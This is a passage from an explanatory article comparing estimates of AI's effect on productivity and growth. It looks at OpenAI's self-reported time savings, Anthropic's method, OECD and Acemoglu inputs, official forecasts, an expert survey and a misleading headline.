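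This approach lets governments prepare without first agreeing on a growth forecast. But it could miss workers who stay employed while AI lowers their pay or job security. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that governments also watch wages and labour's share of income.

### An hour a day at OpenAI's customers

OpenAI's best-known claim, about time saved, comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 firms for its report *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). On average, users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes "per active day". The list of key findings at the front shortens this to "40–60 minutes per day" and puts it under a heading about "measurable" effects, although the figure is the workers' own estimate.

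OpenAI also found that people who used AI for about seven kinds of task reported five times as much time saved as people who used it for about four. It concluded that the benefits "scale directly with depth of use". An equally plausible explanation is that people whose work suits AI both save more time and find more uses for it. On the other hand, 75% of workers said they could now do tasks they couldn't do before. Such tasks are hard to count in an estimate of time saved, so the estimate may leave out part of the benefit.

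Saving an hour a day is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because a worker saves an hour if AI cuts 80% of the time from tasks that would have taken 75 minutes. In METR's reconstruction of the 1.8 points, AI saves 80% of the time on work that earns 11% of wages. The saving is about 9% of all working time, or 42 minutes of an eight-hour day. Anthropic's forecast therefore depends on the average US worker saving about as much time every day as OpenAI's business users think they save on the days when they use AI.

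### What official forecasters assume

Four economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have published one of the more transparent forecasts. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, multiply three numbers for each sector:

- *Exposure* is the share of tasks that AI could make significantly faster. It is 50% to 80% in sectors such as finance and software, and about 10% to 30% in sectors such as farming and construction.
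- The gain on each exposed task is 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results.
- Adoption is the share of firms that use AI in their core business by 2034. For the United States it ranges from 30%, if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, to about 60%, if it spreads as fast as mobile phones.

By this estimate, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The gain is 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, where the sectors exposed to AI are smaller and firms adopt it more slowly.

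Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD adapted Acemoglu's method, but their forecast is much higher. The table compares the two sets of inputs. The OECD team's average exposure and TFP gain follow roughly from its published range if labour's share of income is 64%.

| Input | Acemoglu | OECD economists, slow adoption | OECD economists, fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of the economy | 20% | 28% | 46% |
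| Share of exposed work that uses AI | 23% | 30% | 60% |
| Gain on that work | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Multiplied by labour's share of costs | 53.5% | No | No |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 2.6% | 8.3% |

The assumed gains are nearly the same, so most of the difference comes from how much work AI affects. The labour share also matters, because Acemoglu counts only the saving in labour costs, whereas Filippucci and colleagues assume that a faster worker also gets more done with the same office and computer. That assumption alone multiplies the forecast by 1.9. It is reasonable for desk work, where a worker who finishes one task can start the next with the same equipment.

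This multiplication leaves out the elasticity of substitution (σ), but the omission matters less than it would for a fivefold speedup. If AI made 20% of the work 1.3 times as fast, output would rise by 4.8% with a fixed mix of tasks (σ = 0) and by 6.0% at σ = 2. An earlier OECD forecast, *Miracle or myth* (2024), did address substitution. Two of its scenarios assume that demand is fairly elastic and that workers and capital can move between sectors. Its main scenarios give 0.4 to 0.9 points a year.

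A greater problem is that "30%" could mean 30% less time or 30% more output per hour. Filippucci and colleagues mention both time savings and performance gains in their brief. Taking 30% less time is a speedup of 1.43, and Anthropic's method would use its logarithm, 0.36. Producing 30% more per hour is a speedup of 1.3, which has a logarithm of 0.26.

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is far more cautious. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*, reports that the CBO expects AI to make output 1% higher by 2036 and lists AI as a key uncertainty. Acemoglu's 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a gain of about 1% in output when divided by a labour share of 64%, so the official US forecast is close to that of the best-known sceptic. In the summary of its outlook, the CBO says that AI will speed up productivity growth but gives no figures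 for exposure, saving per task or elasticity, so readers of the summary can't tell which of these keeps the forecast low.

The choice has large consequences for the budget. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade. With full employment, the US deficit in 2035 would be 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%. The faster growth would make output about 3.5% higher after five years, more than the budget office expects from AI by 2036 but less than the OECD economists' slow case after ten years.

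British officials use two different estimates. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites "OECD estimates" of 0.4 to 1.2 points a year for the UK, although Filippucci and colleagues say their work doesn't necessarily represent the OECD's official views. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's budget watchdog, thinks AI could lift productivity growth by up to 0.8 points within ten years, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The Office calls the effect highly uncertain and expects most of it in the second half of the decade.

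These two similar figures probably measure different things. The OECD economists' range is an average over ten years. If the watchdog's 0.8 points is the boost to growth in the tenth year, and the boost builds steadily from zero, its ten-year average is 0.4 points.

### What forecasters expect when asked

Official forecasters have to choose a baseline, but a survey can show how far experts disagree. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public about the US economy. In every group, the median forecast was for GDP to grow 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

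Respondents were forecasting growth from all causes, so the difference of 0.5 to 0.8 points is not an estimate of AI's contribution. To isolate the effect of AI progress, Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Even then, economists forecast growth of 3.5% by 2050. The experts as a whole forecast about 4%, which is at the bottom of the range that Moll and Imas consider reasonable and far below Amodei's.

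The economists forecast modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. They cited slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, possible infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. They contrast this with Cunningham's view that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement. Speed could still play a large role in growth models, because the survey counts slow adoption as part of AI's economic effect. The finding also suggests that impressive new models alone will not end this disagreement. The answers date from March 2026 or earlier, so respondents may now expect faster AI progress. However, many economists could raise that forecast and still expect growth below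 4%.

### Do interests shape the choices?

AI companies benefit when customers and investors expect large gains. OpenAI surveyed people whose employers already pay for its product, and it has a strong incentive to publicise the hour they think they save. Anthropic's forecast assumes everybody will use AI, which also suits a company that sells it.

Other choices by Anthropic made its number smaller. The 200-chat cut-off kept the January forecast at 1.8 points a year instead of about 5, and Appel and colleagues then published adjustments that lowered it further. A company that only wanted a big number would not have done this, although a moderate figure may also be more persuasive than a very large one. Labs also sometimes have an interest in small numbers. When Anthropic estimates how much AI speeds up its own research, a low figure keeps the company below a threshold in its safety policy.

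Moll and Imas think industry insiders predict explosive growth mainly because people extrapolate from their surroundings, though they also list motivated reasoning as a possible reason. Someone who sees AI write most of a company's code may expect the same in hospitals and on building sites. Extrapolation seems more likely than deliberate exaggeration, given how badly people judge even their own speedups. Moll and Imas also have a stake, since they have bet money that growth will stay below 15%.

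Sceptics can also hold on to old numbers. Acemoglu was still defending his low forecast in mid-2026, although its estimates of task savings are based on AI from 2023 or earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether this is due to habit, reputation or conviction. Regardless of motive, the old inputs are a weakness of his forecast, just as selection is a weakness of Anthropic's chat data.

Published data are a better basis for judging these forecasts than guesses about motives. Anthropic releases task-level data from its reports, so other researchers can change the cut-off, the value of σ or the measure of the speedup and see how the forecast changes. They can't check Claude's time estimates this way because the chats are private. In its policy framework, Anthropic recommends that governments require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use AI and how it affects their workforces.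 It also concedes that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story".

### What a claim should state

Readers can check a claim about a task if it gives the time with and without AI and identifies who measured or estimated each. The claim should also state whether the time with AI includes checking the AI's output, and whether people did the task before they had AI. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* describes surveys that ask workers how much time AI saved but don't let them answer that a task took longer. It adds that productivity figures rarely account for the cost of the technology.

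For a national forecast, readers also need to know the share of work that AI affects, whether that share is measured before or after AI is introduced, the value of σ, how many people adopt AI and by when, and how good the AI is. Forecasters should give the unit of the result, because a 1% rise in the level of output over a decade is only 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. They should also specify whether the result is for labour productivity or TFP.

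Many headlines about AI and work leave most of this out. The table shows how much of it appears in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline *AI Saves Workers Up to an Hour a Day, OpenAI Report Finds*.

| Question | Headline | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who saves time? | Workers | Users of ChatGPT Enterprise |
| How does anyone know? | OpenAI found it | Users estimated it themselves |
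| How much time? | Up to an hour | 40 to 60 minutes on average, and 60 to 80 in some jobs |
| How often? | Every day | On days when they use it |

"Up to an hour" understates the saving in the report, because an hour is the top of the range for the average user and some people report saving more than ten hours a week. The other changes make the saving sound larger. The article's first sentence makes it sound larger than the headline does, with firms saving 40 to 60 minutes "per employee per day". The Decoder kept "per active workday" in its story on the same report, but wrote that users "save" the time, without mentioning in that sentence that this was their own estimate.

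A rough calculation shows how much the missing details matter. If a worker saves an hour on an eight-hour day, the same work would have taken nine hours without AI, so the gain is 12.5% on the tasks the worker does now. If the worker uses AI on two days out of five (an invented figure), the gain over the week is 5%. If 40% of a country's workers do the same and earn average pay, national output rises by 2%, or by 1.3% if the saving is 40 minutes. Even these gains assume that nobody rests in the time saved, that the estimates already subtract the time spent writing prompts and checking answers, and that the extra work is worth as much as the old. A more accurate headline would be "Workers at OpenAI's Customers Think AI Saves Them 40 to 60 Minutes on Days They Use It".
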